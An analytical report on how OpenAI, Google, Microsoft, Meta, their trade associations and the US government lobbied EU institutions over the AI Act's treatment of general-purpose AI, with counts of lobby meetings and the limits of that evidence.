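# US Big Tech lobbying in Brussels over the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

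## What was being negotiated, and who could be lobbied?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted it in 2024. In between, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied the EU institutions to narrow the law, directly and through trade associations. They cared most about the rules for general-purpose AI, which can be used for many purposes and includes the models behind ChatGPT.

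### A law that sorts uses by risk

The basic idea of the Act is that the more harm a use of AI could do, the stricter the rules for it. In its 2021 proposal the European Commission considered other designs, from a voluntary labelling scheme to mandatory requirements for every AI system whatever its risk. It settled on binding rules for high-risk uses and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021) distinguishes four levels in that draft, and the final Act has the same four. The European Commission gives examples of each in its overview of the law:

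- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans the practice outright. One example is social scoring, which means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour.
- High risk: the system may go on the market only if it meets a set of strict requirements. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is in this group.
- Transparency risk: people must know what they are dealing with. A chatbot's users, for instance, must learn that they are talking to a machine.
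- Minimal or no risk: the Act adds no rules. Spam filters are here, along with the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU.

Much of the early argument was about the high-risk group, because that is where the costs fall. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must assess and reduce the system's risks, use good-quality data, keep logs, write detailed technical documentation and design for human oversight. It must then demonstrate that it has met these requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. It also needs a quality management system, a set of documented internal procedures for keeping its products compliant.

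The Act's likely cost to companies also became a point of dispute. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost for a small or medium-sized firm with one high-risk system at up to €400,000. The figures drew on a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had led for the Commission, and CEPS objected to them. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), a new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain, and only a firm that had no such system would pay the full amount. CEPS suspected that the €400,000 came from adding the €330,000 and the €71,400. It also objected to the €31 billion estimate, which seemed to apply a 17 per cent compliance cost to all AI investment, because it had meant that rate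 only for high-risk systems whose makers did not already meet any of the requirements.

CEPS has the stronger argument here, and it is hard to dismiss as hostile to industry, because Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, describes it as a think tank with funding from all the Big Tech companies. Still, the calculations don't undermine Mueller's point in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate came down to the share of AI systems that would count as high-risk. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent. A company that could get its product off the high-risk list would avoid nearly all of these costs, whatever the detailed requirements turned out to be.

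### Why general-purpose AI did not fit

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, ties this term to the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. CV-sorting software has an obvious intended purpose, but a large language model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and its maker may have neither use in mind.

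The Commission did not at first regard this as a gap. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes Council minutes in which the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". The reasoning is coherent, since if somebody turns a general model into a hiring tool, that tool is high-risk and its provider has to comply, but it leaves open whether the provider is able to do so.

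Suppose company A trains a language model, company B builds a CV-ranking product on top of it, and employer C uses the product to screen applicants. The final Act calls A the provider of a general-purpose AI model, B a "downstream provider", and C the "deployer" (the "user" in the 2021 draft). A law that regulates uses of AI puts the heavy duties on B. But B did not collect A's training data and may never see it, so B will struggle to show that it is sound. A knows the data but does not know that B is ranking CVs, and cannot test for the dangers of every product that someone might build.

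The duties could fall on the companies that make large models, on the firms that apply the technology, or on both. The large model makers wanted them on the firms that apply it. Critics answered that this would move the burden from a few very rich companies to many small ones. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, told Schyns that the alliance had advised its members not to sign an industry letter against rules for general-purpose AI. It saw no benefit in the letter for small companies. The negotiations did not settle the legal question of whether rules for general-purpose models contradict the risk-based approach, which Ebers (2024) still raises.

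Two terms in the lobbying papers can confuse readers. People in this debate often use "deployer" for both the firm that builds an application (B) and the firm that uses it (C), so a call to put responsibility on deployers may be aimed at either or both. In 2023 Parliament introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, but the final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead.

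Direct compliance costs were probably small for the model makers themselves. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that the duties in Parliament's draft would cost the maker of a general-purpose model between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of the capital spent on building it. The think tank chose its assumptions to push the figure up: San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months, and a second external evaluation after the model fails the first. If the estimate is even roughly right, compliance costs cannot explain why these companies lobbied so hard. Disclosure, outside scrutiny and legal responsibility are likelier reasons.

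### Three institutions and a closed room

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws. Parliament and the Council then amend them and have to agree on a single text. They do this "on equal footing", according to the European Parliament's early briefing *Artificial intelligence act*.

Lobbyists had their first chance to influence the AI Act before there was a text. In 2020 the Commission held a public consultation on its plans for AI and received 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from companies and business associations. It also took advice from a 52-member expert group. Schyns found that nearly half of the members represented businesses, including Google and IBM. The officials who drafted the proposal remained worth lobbying after it came out, since the Commission also takes part in the final negotiations. Officially it is a neutral mediator there, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte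 by byte* (2023) argues that lobbyists treated it as a negotiating party. They had some reason to, since the Commission put forward its own compromise during the talks on which systems should count as high-risk.

In Parliament, two committees shared responsibility for the AI Act, one for the internal market and consumer protection and one for civil liberties. Each had a rapporteur, the member (MEP) who steers a law through Parliament. These were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, of the liberal Renew group. The other political groups appointed shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. MEPs filed thousands of amendments to the act, and lobbyists can supply MEPs or parliamentary staff with wording for them. One parliamentary assistant told Schyns that good lobbyists prefer to meet assistants and political advisers, because those staff "do the drafting".

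The Council is less transparent. National officials go through the text article by article in a working party, ambassadors settle what the officials cannot, and ministers give formal approval. The government holding the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, writes the compromise drafts. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a paper from that autumn with restricted distribution, contains Denmark's written comments on the first 29 articles and four annexes. A company that persuades a ministry in Copenhagen or Paris can therefore have its argument presented in Brussels as a government's position. Foreign governments also lobby the Council. In September 2022 the United States sent the Czech presidency a non-paper, an informal document that states a government's views without committing it to them.

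Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, negotiators from both meet the Commission in trilogues, which are closed to the public. They work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's version and one for the draft agreement. At this stage a lobbyist mostly argues for the milder of the existing versions, or for a new compromise between them, and can do so through any of the three institutions. A lobbyist who knows the current wording of the draft agreement has a large advantage.

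### From proposal to law

EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD* officially records the formal steps, as does the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* for the first two. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) adds the ambassadors' vote.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its negotiating position |
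| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position, and trilogues start the same month |
| November 2023 | The trilogue reaches deadlock, and Parliament's negotiators walk out |
| 8–9 December 2023 | The negotiators reach a political deal |
| 2 February 2024 | The member states' ambassadors approve the final text |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament votes for the Act |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopts it |
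| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

Sources disagree on the date of the deal. Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* gives 8 December, at the end of a round of talks that lasted more than 37 hours. European Sources Online gives 9 December.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about a week before the Council adopted its position. So the governments had done nearly all their work on general-purpose AI before most of the public had heard of it, while Parliament still had half a year left to settle its own position.

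The Act's duties apply in stages after its entry into force. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Those for high-risk uses such as hiring will apply only from 2 December 2027, after the EU postponed them in 2026.

### The companies, their associations and the people watching them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was a newcomer to Brussels. Its largest investor was Microsoft, which sells software and cloud computing and was building ChatGPT into its Office products in early 2023. Google develops its own models and described itself to the Commission as an "AI first company". Meta, formerly Facebook, runs social networks and trains large models.

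Four trade groups recur in the record. CCIA Europe is the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple. DigitalEurope has more than a hundred companies and about forty national associations as members. The companies include Microsoft and Meta but also Siemens, SAP and BMW, so its positions don't reflect only the views of US tech companies. BSA | The Software Alliance represents makers of business software; Microsoft, still a member, created it in 1988, according to Schyns. AmCham EU, the American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union, has about 160 member companies, most of them American and many outside the technology sector. Because the memberships overlap, a letter from two of these groups may represent the same company's view twice.

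Outsiders know about the lobbying from four kinds of evidence. Freedom-of-information requests, mainly to the Commission and the Swedish government, have produced emails, minutes and position papers, which are the best guide to what companies asked for. Published meeting lists show who met whom, though the disclosure rules leave gaps. The EU's Transparency Register lists the lobbying budgets that organisations declare. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) uses it to report digital industry totals of €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, but these cover the industry's lobbying on all EU laws. The fourth kind is interviews, such as those that Schyns and colleagues held with about a dozen Brussels insiders, some of them anonymous. Apart from the occasional interview, none of this evidence shows why a negotiator changed a clause.

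Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that works for lobbying transparency, gathered most of this evidence. Both campaign for limits on corporate lobbying. They ran a joint petition against the secrecy of trilogues, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants lawmakers to learn from the treatment of the tobacco industry, which it says is excluded from lobbying them. Their campaigning is a reason to be cautious about their conclusions, but less so about the documents, because Corporate Europe Observatory published the Swedish files in full and anyone can check its quotations. Google and Meta did not reply to questions for the February 2023 report, and Microsoft said it was unable to comment. When the two watchdogs made similar charges over a later package of changes to EU digital law, DigitalEurope rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims and CCIA declined to comment,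 according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

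## What did the companies and their trade groups ask for?

The companies and their trade groups wanted the AI Act to regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying general-purpose models mostly unregulated. They differed on the details, and some of their requests, such as those on copyright and energy use, had little to do with this aim. OpenAI's requests are the easiest to examine because its main position paper is public in full.

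### OpenAI's white paper

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, quoted in Perrigo's TIME investigation *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), OpenAI was worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. An anonymous Commission source told Perrigo that the employees feared "overregulation" but did not explain what good regulation would look like.

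OpenAI did explain it three months later, in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials, which TIME published. Its main concern was a draft that the French presidency of the Council had written that June. Under this draft, a provider of general-purpose AI could avoid the new duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons" to think that people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not studying how people could misuse their models, because those that did would lose the exemption. It wanted to delete the misuse clause and exempt any provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

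The objection is good, but the remedy would have suited OpenAI very well. Providers would have carried out the assessments themselves, and OpenAI said it was already doing most of what the new conditions required.

In the white paper, OpenAI also opposed an amendment in the April 2022 draft report of Parliament's two lead committees. The amendment would have classed systems as high-risk if they generated text that a reader could falsely take for authentic human writing, or certain realistic fakes of real people. OpenAI argued that this could make GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and the image generator DALL·E high-risk merely because they were capable of producing such content. It wanted lawmakers to rely instead on Article 52, the draft Act's transparency rules, which could require providers to watermark content or keep a way of checking whether their system had made it.

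The draft required a new conformity assessment after every "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. OpenAI feared that this would delay safety fixes, such as urgent responses to new forms of hate speech, so it also asked to exempt changes that reduce risk and that nobody could reasonably expect to harm health, safety or fundamental rights. If harm appeared later, the provider would have to undo the change and have it assessed before using it again. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the assessments might not apply to general-purpose providers, so the exemption mattered mainly for high-risk applications that it or its customers might build.

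Finally, OpenAI wanted narrower high-risk categories in education and employment. One of its customers used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, and the draft Act could be read as covering this because it listed "advertising vacancies" as part of recruitment. The draft could also be read as covering tools that write exam questions for a teacher to edit. OpenAI accepted that a system should be high-risk if it makes hiring decisions or is a primary input to them, but its suggested wording covered only systems "intended to make decisions" about a candidate's suitability. Although that wording mentioned screening applications, the maker of a CV-ranking tool could have argued that its product only advises the recruiter who makes the decision.

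Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up the white paper for TIME as "trust us to self-regulate". In his view, OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safeguards, but refused as soon as anyone suggested making those safeguards the legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked it for an overview of how it deployed its systems safely, and that it had commented on the draft as it stood in September 2022. It added that it had supported the later decision to treat foundation models as a separate category. Leufer's criticism is slightly too harsh, because OpenAI did offer to put misuse assessments and safeguards into the law, though as conditions for an exemption rather than a minimum standard for everyone.

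The lobbying continued after the release of ChatGPT. On 31 March 2023 OpenAI demonstrated the chatbot's safety features to the Commission and stressed the importance of "learning by operating", its term for releasing a model and adjusting it in response to public use. It told officials that instructions could make the model refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that researchers had already got around such refusals with jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to ignore its safety rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had asked her for "flexibility".

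In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Congress to set up an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. The same month he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act. He said OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He later withdrew the warning and said the company had no plans to leave.

### The argument about unknown uses

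OpenAI had asked for an exemption with conditions. Microsoft went further in an open letter to the Czech presidency of the Council in autumn 2022, saying it saw "no need" for a specific section on general-purpose AI. Google took a similar position. In a paper of 11 July 2022 for the Commission, which Schyns obtained, it argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for such systems. It also complained to the Commission that the French draft shifted the burden completely to the providers of general-purpose AI. Marian Croak, a Google vice president, had made the same case publicly in April 2022 at a conference that Google sponsored and where Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei also appeared.

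The companies' best argument is that a maker cannot assess a risk without knowing the use. Microsoft wrote in its letter that without a known purpose, there was no way to comply with any of the high-risk requirements. The argument has merit. To assess a CV-ranking tool, a provider has to ask which applicants it might treat unfairly, how many errors are tolerable and when a recruiter should step in. The maker of a general language model cannot answer any of these questions in advance.

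The usual answer is that some risks are already in the model before anyone chooses a use for it. Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, argued in a policy brief that certain risks must be addressed during design and early development. It objected to letting providers "shield themselves from responsibility" by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. But it also criticised proposals that would put all the duties on the original provider and none on the firms that adapt the model. *The AI Act and Foundation Models*, a later Mozilla paper for the trilogues, called for due diligence along the whole value chain, "starting at the top". Researchers made a similar case in the AI Now Institute's brief *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, which had more than 50 institutional and individual signatories.

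The strength of the argument about unknown uses also depends on how a company sells its model. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to the model and receive its output online while OpenAI keeps the model itself. These customers lack the training data and cannot repair a fault in the model, but OpenAI can see much of what they do. It wrote in the white paper that the API allowed it to review sign-ups, implement technical oversight and stop repeated abuse, and that it gave extra scrutiny to proposed applications in fields such as law, medicine and finance. The argument is therefore weaker for a company that controls access to its model than for one that publishes the model for anyone to download. It doesn't justify exempting either company from duties that don't depend on the use, such as documenting how it trained the model.

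Microsoft added economic and geopolitical arguments. Days after the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, Microsoft asked for a meeting to discuss how the Act would affect Europe's position relative to the United States and "especially China", where regulation was lighter and investment was growing fast. In July 2021 it discussed the Act's possible effects on start-ups and small firms with the head of the Commission department in charge of the proposal.

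### The trilogue papers of 2023

In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for providers of foundation models in a new Article 28b. They would have to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and report on environmental impact. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Google, Microsoft and Meta responded by sending papers to member state governments and suggesting exact wording for changes to the articles.

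Meta's contribution was the longest, a 134-page table sent to governments. It followed the format of the trilogue document, but had "Meta's suggestion" in place of the draft agreement and gave reasons for rewording dozens of articles and sub-articles. An official who agreed with Meta on some point could have copied the wording. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that rights groups, with far less money and staff, struggle to produce anything comparable.

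Microsoft and Google no longer fully agreed on who should carry the duties. Microsoft welcomed Parliament's approach as "more targeted" than the Council's, which it thought would treat many low-risk general-purpose systems as high-risk. It still wanted to exempt foundation models that were not placed on the market, and by 13 October it argued that the rules should cover only the most capable models. Google wrote in September that the law should cover only the most capable models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses", so even the most powerful model would have had no special duties as long as people used it for low-risk tasks.

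By October the negotiators were considering different tiers of duties, with extra requirements for "very capable foundation models" and for "general purpose AI systems at scale". Google replied with *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), which asked them to reject the tier for systems "at scale". For the most advanced models, it proposed a code of practice that the Commission would draw up with industry and AI experts. If there had to be another tier, voluntary codes or similar forums would settle which models belonged in it and what their makers had to do. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced foundation models. The paper's actual proposal was milder, though it would have left few binding duties.

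Much of Google's paper is about how to identify a risky model. The negotiators were considering measures such as the computing power used in training and the number of users. Google pointed out that two models can use the same computing power when only one has gone through careful safety testing, and that small models such as Mistral 7B performed surprisingly well for their size. A model with few users can also do great damage if they make decisions in critical sectors. Google preferred to test what a model can do, and compared this to crash-testing a car instead of inspecting how the factory built it.

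These are fair criticisms of computing power as a measure of danger, but they are a less convincing reason not to use it at all, because a threshold can be used only to choose which models get a closer look. Google admitted that the benchmarks it preferred were "not commonly established or defined", so a law that relied on them would have had to wait for them to be developed. The paper is also inconsistent about whether there is any risk to test for. It describes very capable models as having new capabilities that could present new risks, but defends self-assessment on the ground that foundation models "of any capability" present no concrete risk.

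Microsoft also wanted to remove references to independent experts from Parliament's text. Google opposed compulsory external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, arguing that the field had no settled standards, qualified testers were scarce, and one tester might see the secrets of several competing companies. It offered to disclose its red-teaming methods but not the results. The lack of standards and testers was a real problem in 2023 and would have justified a delay or strict confidentiality rules. Under Google's proposal, however, regulators would have known how a company had tested its model but not what it had found.

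All three companies opposed the copyright summary. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft called it "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta thought that the AI Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". All three were facing copyright lawsuits, which gave them an obvious reason not to publish lists of what they had used. Meta's argument does not depend on that motive, however, and the German digital association Bitkom made it too. Bitkom's *AI Act Trilogue Negotiations on requirements referring to copyright* maintained that copyright provisions did not belong in the Act, but offered a compromise in case the negotiators included them anyway.

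Google and Meta also objected to environmental reporting, and Microsoft wanted the text to refer to "energy efficiency" instead of "environmental impact". Microsoft's wording would have left out water use, and a model that uses little energy per answer can still consume an enormous amount in total.

On labelling, Microsoft wanted the transparency duty to apply only to "image, audio and video", and Google only to "deep fakes". Either wording would have excluded text, which is most of what a chatbot like ChatGPT produces. In its October paper, Google added that labels and watermarks should remain voluntary until the technology was more mature. A year earlier, OpenAI had cited the same transparency rules to argue that its models did not need to be classed as high-risk. If the EU had accepted both OpenAI's argument and the narrower labelling duty, AI-generated text would have been neither classed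 as high-risk nor subject to labelling.

Parliament's draft allowed a provider to opt out of the high-risk rules if it thought its system posed no significant risk, but required it to notify the authorities. Microsoft supported the opt-out but wanted to drop the notification, arguing that the authorities lacked the resources to deal with it. Under its proposal, companies would keep their assessments and hand them over on request, but an authority is unlikely to request an assessment of a system it doesn't know about. Companies outside the general-purpose AI business also wanted looser categories. Uber, for example, complained that the draft classified all AI in employment as high-risk rather than case by case.

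### Trade groups and the US government

The associations mostly repeated the companies' central argument, but they could present it as the view of a whole industry. In September 2022, BSA | The Software Alliance led a joint statement by ten associations against including general-purpose AI in the Act. BSA (2022) presented this position as a defence of the risk-based approach, arguing that general-purpose AI is mainly used in low-risk cases and that the proposed duties would hurt developers and users "large and small".

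BSA's ability to speak for small companies was disputed. The European Digital SME Alliance had advised its members not to sign, but Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations, signed. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Allied for Startups told Schyns that it consults its member associations on all its positions, and it says that its sponsors have no vote. It also argued that the proposed duties would cover many European start-ups. Three MEPs had earlier complained to Parliament's president about "covert misleading ways" of influencing lawmakers, and Allied for Startups was among the organisations they meant. That complaint was about a different law, the Digital Services Act, and there had been no public follow-up by February 2023.

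The sponsorship is a good reason not to treat the signature as independent evidence of what start-ups wanted, though none of this shows that the sponsors dictated the position. Start-ups that train their own general-purpose models would have had an interest in lighter rules, but those that build on another company's model had more to lose if that company was exempted.

In 2022, DigitalEurope argued that the right responsibilities should go to "the right actor in the AI value chain", and that companies should be free to arrange this in their contracts. Contracts can work well between firms of similar size, but a small company that buys access to a model from Google or Microsoft can rarely negotiate.

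The associations became more active as the trilogues went on. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) describes a joint letter of 29 September from associations including CCIA and BSA. They asked the negotiators to concentrate on high-risk uses, not to impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems, and to let developers prohibit high-risk uses, a kind of disclaimer that Mozilla considered a loophole. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies with Big Tech firms on its board, published what appears to be the same letter as *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023). The signatories say they represent developers, deployers and users of AI, whose interests on this question differed.

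In late November, with the talks deadlocked over foundation models, two more joint statements followed within days. DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) appealed to competitiveness, noting that only 8 per cent of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75 per cent by 2030. The Act can hardly have been the main cause of this gap, since it was not yet law. DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023) returned to the older principle that the Act should regulate uses of AI, not types of technology.

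The US government pressed the same point. Schyns dates its first non-paper to September 2022, while Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), a post by a European think tank, gives 24 October. The discrepancy may come from the title of the US government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), which refers to changes the Czech presidency made in September. The US government wanted the Act to separate the responsibilities of a general-purpose system's original maker from those of the firms that turn it into a high-risk product. It argued that makers may have "limited visibility" of later uses, and that risk-management duties for all of them would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible. It also wanted to delete any clause that forced makers to share trade secrets with other providers.

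This is very close to what Google had told the Commission in July, but the resemblance doesn't prove that Google or anyone else in the industry supplied the text. Much of the non-paper concerns the US government's own interests. It begins with police and border cooperation, and in it the US government warned that American agencies might stop sharing information if the Act exposed their methods to EU regulators. Other requests would have helped companies more directly. The US government wanted a narrower definition of AI that excluded simple rule-based software, a separate risk assessment for each system, and an appeals process for companies that thought their products had been wrongly classified as high-risk. It also objected to a reference to Europe's "digital sovereignty" in the article on technical standards, because it feared the wording could keep out non-European products.

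A second American non-paper in August 2023 suggested edits for the trilogues. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Politico, highlights the document's proposal that the experts who would check foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent, not fully so. Microsoft had wanted to remove the experts from the text altogether.

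## How much access did they have, and how reliable are the counts?

Businesses held most of the published meetings about AI with MEPs and senior Commission officials, and Google met them most often. But many contacts were never published, so the figures are a minimum. US tech companies may not have accounted for most of the meetings, because "industry" in these counts also includes firms such as Siemens and Bosch.

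### Two counts of meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory made two counts of lobby meetings on AI in Parliament. For each, Parltrack, a project that collects Parliament's public data, copied the meeting records that MEPs had published online. The researchers then picked out the entries that mentioned AI and sorted the lobbyists by type.

The first data collection, on 16 January 2023, recorded 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 different lobbyists. Schyns attributed 391 of the meetings to companies and 174 to trade associations, for a business total of 565, or 55.8 per cent, which the report rounds to 56. Google had 28 meetings, the European consumer organisation BEUC 18, Microsoft 14 and Meta 10.

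The second collection, on 12 October 2023, covered 277 meetings from that year only, 185 of them with business. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings, while MEPs were discussing duties for general-purpose AI. AmCham EU had seven meetings that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Google had ten with commissioners and their cabinets (personal staffs), while all civil society groups together had twelve.

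| | Parliament, to 16 January 2023 | Parliament, 2023 to 12 October | Senior Commission officials, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meetings on AI | 1,012 | 277 | 97 |
| With companies and trade associations | 565 (56%) | 185 (67%) | 84 (87%) |
| With civil society | 130 (13%) | about one in ten | 12 (12%) |
| With academia and research | 127 (13%) | not given | 1 (1%) |

The keyword searches found meetings about AI, which were not necessarily about the AI Act. Both would have missed a meeting listed only as "digital policy". The first search also included any entry that mentioned AIDA, a parliamentary committee on AI, but the published method for the second does not mention AIDA, so the rise from 56 to 67 per cent is not a strict like-for-like comparison.

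Late entries are another problem. In January 2023 Parltrack found 35,287 lobby meetings on all subjects. In October it found 51,846, including 12,924 held in 2023. The other 38,922 were from earlier years, at least 3,600 more than it had found in January, probably because MEPs published many meetings months after holding them. If so, the October count is probably also too low, especially for the summer and autumn, when the trilogues were under way.

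### Who had to publish their meetings

Publishing meetings was voluntary for most MEPs while Parliament was working out its position. The old rules, set out in the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2024), required only rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists, and only for the laws they were handling. In June 2020, about two-thirds of members had published none, according to Agence Europe's *Only 32% of MEPs reported meetings with lobbies*.

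Even the members who had to publish their meetings did not always do so. Some entered them only after Schyns contacted them. No one in the far-right Identity and Democracy group, including its two shadow rapporteurs, reported any meetings.

These gaps probably make the business share look too small. The Greens published their meetings more readily than other groups in 2020. Together with the Left, they reported nearly half of all civil society meetings on AI but only 13 per cent of industry meetings. The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group accounted for 61 per cent of industry meetings. If the groups that met more companies also published less, the true business share was above the reported 56 per cent.

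Parliamentary assistants hardly appear in the counts because they did not have to report meetings, although they do much of the drafting. Parliament tightened the rules in September 2023 in response to corruption allegations (European Parliament, *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*, 2023). Since 1 November 2023, every MEP has had to publish scheduled meetings with lobbyists and with representatives of non-EU governments, including those an assistant attends on the member's behalf. By then the second count was over and the political deal was five weeks away. The new rule does not mention the political groups' own advisers, who also do drafting.

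The reform greatly increased the number of published meetings. In *Who really has the EU's ear?*, Kergueno (2026) found 63,518 in less than two years of the current Parliament, compared with 64,151 in the whole previous term.

Until 2025, the Commission's duty to publish meetings applied only to commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, about 400 people according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency*. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) now requires all managers down to head of unit to publish their meetings, with minutes, within two weeks. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* counted 5,813 published meetings in the first months of the new Commission, against 2,183 over a similar period of the previous one. Some of the increase may come from more meetings taking place, but it suggests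 that the 97 meetings on AI were only part of the contact between lobbyists and Commission managers.

The new rule exempts meetings held to supply information that the Commission has directly and specifically requested. OpenAI described its 2022 white paper as a response to a request from policymakers, so a meeting on a similar paper today might still go unpublished.

The Council is the largest gap in the counts. According to Transparency International EU's *Lobby transparency deal*, national diplomats in Brussels did not have to declare lobby meetings, and the Council's lawyers considered the member states' permanent representations, where these diplomats work, to be outside the Council. An EU official told Schyns that such contacts were entirely the responsibility of each member state. The contacts did take place, since Facebook told the Commission in October 2021 that it was in touch with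 member states about the AI Act.

Some representations now publish more. Denmark's permanent representation to the EU lists its ambassadors' meetings with lobbyists. In 2025, when Denmark held the Council presidency for six months, the ambassador and deputy met only registered lobbyists. But Agence Europe's *According to Civil Society Europe, level of transparency of Permanent Representations* reported that an April 2025 study found the representations' transparency "considerably uneven".

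Meetings with national ministries are even harder to examine. Vidal and a colleague spent more than a year asking seven European governments for records of their meetings with Big Tech companies about AI (Vidal 2025). Spain's economy ministry refused to release minutes because it considered them internal notes. Denmark's digital ministry confirmed that meetings took place but said nobody had taken minutes, and Germany's chancellery said answering would take extensive work. Other governments sent heavily redacted documents. Sweden's release of the trilogue papers was unusually generous.

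### Is this normal for Brussels?

Business dominates most lobbying in Brussels, so a business majority in meetings is not unusual in itself. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with Corporate Europe Observatory, cites figures showing that business had 69 per cent of meetings with commissioners' cabinets in 2025 (40 per cent for companies and 29 per cent for business associations), while NGOs had 16 per cent. The NGO share had been 22 per cent under the previous Commission, which proposed and negotiated the AI Act.

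A closer comparison is with the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two laws on online platforms that the EU was negotiating at about the same time. In *The Lobby Network*, Bank, Duffy and colleagues (2021) found that industry lobbyists had 75 per cent of more than 270 meetings on those proposals. The 87 per cent for AI is high even by that standard, but with only 97 meetings on AI, the difference is about eleven meetings.

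For Parliament, there is no equally good basis for comparison. Kergueno notes that only slightly more than half of MEPs log lobbyists under their official names in the Transparency Register, which makes it very hard to sort meetings by type of organisation. Companies and business associations make up 47 per cent of the organisations in the register, but that share is little guide to how often each would normally meet an MEP. It is therefore unclear whether 56 or even 67 per cent is unusual.

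US Big Tech also had a smaller share of the meetings than the reports' titles suggest. In the first Parliament count, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had 52 meetings, which is 5 per cent of all meetings and 13 per cent of those with individual companies. Siemens had more than Meta, and Bosch and the Chinese company Huawei were close behind with nine each. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, had eleven. Trade associations such as DOT Europe add to the companies' reach, but they would have to account for many more meetings to change this conclusion.

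Big Tech companies were more prominent in the Commission than in Parliament. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the five organisations with the most AI meetings at the Commission in 2023 were all Big Tech companies. The evidence for privileged access is therefore much stronger for the top of the Commission than for Parliament.

### What the spending figures include

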